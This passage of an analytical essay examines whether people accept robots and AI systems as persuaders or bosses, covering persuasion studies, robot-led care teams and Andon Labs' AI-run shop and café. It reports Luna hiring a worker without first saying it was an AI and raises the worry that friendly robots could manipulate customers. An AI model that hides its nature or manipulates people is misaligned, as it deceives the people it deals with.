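In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) varied a robot's "formal authority", meaning whether it acted as a peer or an authority figure, and its "real authority", meaning whether it controlled money that people could win or lose. Their definition of real authority is narrower than Aghion and Tirole's, which covers any effective control over a decision. In French and Raven's terms, controlling the money gave the robot reward and coercive power.

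A robot called Pepper, in a friendly version and an authoritative one, tried to influence people's answers in tests of attention and memory. According to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*, people were more comfortable with the friendly version and more persuaded by it. They described the authoritative version as "inhuman" and "creepy". One possible explanation, given in the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, is that men may defy authority figures more than women do and see such a robot as a threat to their status or autonomy.

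According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, most people who dealt with the authoritative robot were changing their answers to follow its hints by the end of the study, and all the participants finished. So a robot that acts like a boss persuades people less than a friendly one does, but people do not necessarily ignore it.

Hou and colleagues conclude more broadly that the usual ways of displaying power are likely to backfire when a robot uses them. They cite other evidence, including an experiment in which people watching videos trusted a dominant robot less than a submissive one. In another study, people complied less with a robot's punishment than with a person's.

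However, some studies in the same review point the other way. In a series of experiments that Young and colleagues modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, people consistently obeyed a robot. A robot exercise coach that used harsh language seemed less friendly than a polite one, but people exercised harder for it. In another experiment, people usually followed a human experimenter's instructions over a robot's, but they followed the robot's when they saw it as a member of their own group and the human had little authority.

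These results conflict less than they seem, because liking a robot, believing it and obeying it are different responses. Saunderson and Nejat measured whether people changed their answers, and that depends a lot on trust. A manager can often get staff to do their work even if they neither like nor believe her, because they have agreed to do what she asks. So a robot's failure to persuade people as an authority figure is weak evidence that it would fail as a supervisor.

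The persuasion results also suggest that giving a machine a low rank may not keep its influence low. A robot that seems friendly and harmless may persuade people more often than one that gives orders, and people may be less on their guard against it. Hou and colleagues mention other researchers' warning that robots could manipulate people by being too cute. Cosmos quotes a similar worry, that banks or restaurants could use persuasive robots in financial situations without oversight. Such a robot could determine what customers buy even if it were formally everyone's subordinate.

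### Patients and robot-led teams

Patients have a different interest in a robot's rank from the people who work with it, because patients have to live with whatever the team decides. Ilana Shanks and four colleagues published research in 2024 on how people respond to healthcare teams made up of a person and a robot. The Academy of Marketing Science summarises the results in *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters*.

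People did not much like being served by a mixed team of humans and robots, and they liked it less when the robot was the leader. They saw a robot leader as less powerful or capable than a human one, and as having less legitimate authority. They also felt more anxious, which reduced their trust, satisfaction, and willingness to come back or recommend the service. People who were comfortable with hierarchy were less likely to react this way.

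Giving people a choice, even a minor one such as the robot's colour, made them more willing to accept a robot in the team. So did stressing what the robot could do better than a person, such as processing large amounts of data, speaking several languages or being available at any hour.

So acceptance depends partly on ability, or at least on what people hear about it. This gives some support to the view that people will accept machines in higher positions as the machines improve. But accepting a robot as a teammate is a smaller step than accepting it as the leader, and the researchers still advise hospitals always to put a nurse or doctor clearly in charge. Even demonstrated accuracy may not be enough. Hinds and colleagues cite a report that patients preferred a cardiologist's reading of their electrocardiograms even when an automated system was right 20% more often.

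The people who built Lego models for Gombolay and colleagues, by contrast, were most eager to work again with the robot that assigned all their jobs. They had less at stake than a patient and were handing off a tedious chore. We can't infer from either result how people in general feel about robots in charge.

The advice to present robots as assistants is meant to make customers comfortable, and a hospital could follow it without giving the nurse any real say. Patients' anxiety is a good reason to put a competent person in charge, but it doesn't justify pretending to have done so.

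### An AI manager in San Francisco

Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported for Time on a shop managed by an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs, the startup that created the agent and called it Luna, gave it $100,000, internet access and a company credit card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

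Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with the camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It rejected applicants who were studying computer science or physics because they had no retail experience. By the time of the dismissal it had hired three people, one of whom spoke to a reporter for Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*. Andon Labs was the workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay. A separate system checked Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerted the lab if Luna broke them.

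One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could bring a written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could bring shorter hours or dismissal. But it lost track of the handbook, and the logs in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* show that it repeatedly excused the worker. When the worker expected to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" and that the first hour was always quiet, but the worker didn't clock in until 11:08.

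Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a verbal warning, because no earlier formal step was on file. It added that it was ready to go further if the lab saw a reason to. A staff member then told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline, and asked it to "think about if this is really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, told Time that the staff member's request had been "a leading question", according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*.

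The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says instead that Luna had issued progressive warnings for months. The logs are better evidence than the article, and Luna's statement that it had no formal step on file contradicts it.

Luna had authority over the shop's staff and Andon Labs had authority over Luna, an arrangement familiar to many human managers. But in the dismissal that made headlines, a person reopened the case, supplied the missing facts, hinted at the answer and approved the result. Andon Labs called it the first dismissal by an AI boss that it knew of, but it would be at least as accurate to say that the lab dismissed its employee after consulting an AI manager.

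The lab later replayed the case on seven leading AI models and said that most would have made the same decision. The replay shows how models respond once someone presents the case to them, but Luna's main failure was not noticing that there was a case. A newer model did not obviously fix this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

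Luna also gave an order it could not enforce. When the late worker wrote that they were heading out during a shift, Luna told them to stop because nobody else was there. The door camera soon showed an empty shop with the door open. A human manager on the premises might also have failed to stop the worker, but she could have served the customers.

### Was the dismissal fair?

Petersson defends the decision by saying that the shop had a clearly stated policy. The policy was less clear in practice, because it counted unexcused late arrivals and Luna had kept excusing them. A worker has a fair complaint if a manager says lateness is no problem and later treats it as grounds for dismissal. That complaint may not hold here, since the worker apparently knew from offline conversations with people at the lab that the lateness was a problem. If so, the fairness of the dismissal depended mostly on what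 those people had said rather than on Luna's conduct.

Petersson and Felix Carson, another employee at the shop, both thought a human manager would have acted sooner. With so many late shifts, they are probably right, but there was no second shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna's leniency was good for the worker while it lasted. Petersson told Business Insider, in a remark repeated in News Anyway, that the experiment had not shown an AI boss to be more ruthless than a person. He also warned in Time that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, so today's leniency may be a poor guide to how later AI managers will behave.

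The shop's finances are hard to interpret too. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, and Petersson blamed this partly on Luna's management and business decisions. But the rent was $7,500 a month. If the shop paid it from the same account, rent made up $37,500 of the $38,814 drop. A new shop with a human manager might well have lost as much.

Andon Labs called the dismissal "a single event" in a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The lab's stated goal is to show that AI can hire and manage people, so it had an interest in publicity, although it published logs that made its manager look weak. A demonstration like this can show that something is possible and reveal unexpected problems, such as a manager that forgets its own rules, but not how often AI managers would make such mistakes or whether they would be better or worse than human ones.

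### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an AI manager called Mona. According to Fortune (2026), the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without help. Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but the San Francisco logs do not support this.

In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of what followed. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's strangest orders to customers.

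Few employees would dare display a human manager's mistakes to customers. The shelf suggests that Mona had a manager's position without the respect that competence usually brings, and the baristas reacted rather like the students who blamed a supervisor called Chip. The shelf may also have been just a good joke that brought in customers.

Andon Labs put Luna and Mona in charge because it wanted to see what would happen, and it could do so because it owned the business. Neither got the job by outperforming a human manager. A machine therefore doesn't need superior ability to become someone's boss, and being better at the work doesn't guarantee that people will stay in charge.

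### Working for a machine because you need the work

Carson described Luna as a lenient manager, but he didn't like having an AI boss. "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work," he told Time, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. He hoped AI managers would not become common. An observer who recorded only behaviour would have counted him as accepting a machine's authority, because he came to work and did what it asked.

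Students who work with a robot for 20 minutes in a laboratory study don't need the job, and they can complain about their supervisor without risk. Their answers are a good guide to first impressions, but reveal little about what people would put up with for a wage or come to like after a year.

Employees can agree to take instructions from an AI manager only if they know they will have one. Luna, the AI manager at Andon Market, told one applicant that it was an AI and had no face only after the applicant remarked during the interview that its camera was off. An applicant who didn't mention the camera might have accepted the job without knowing that an AI would be giving the orders.
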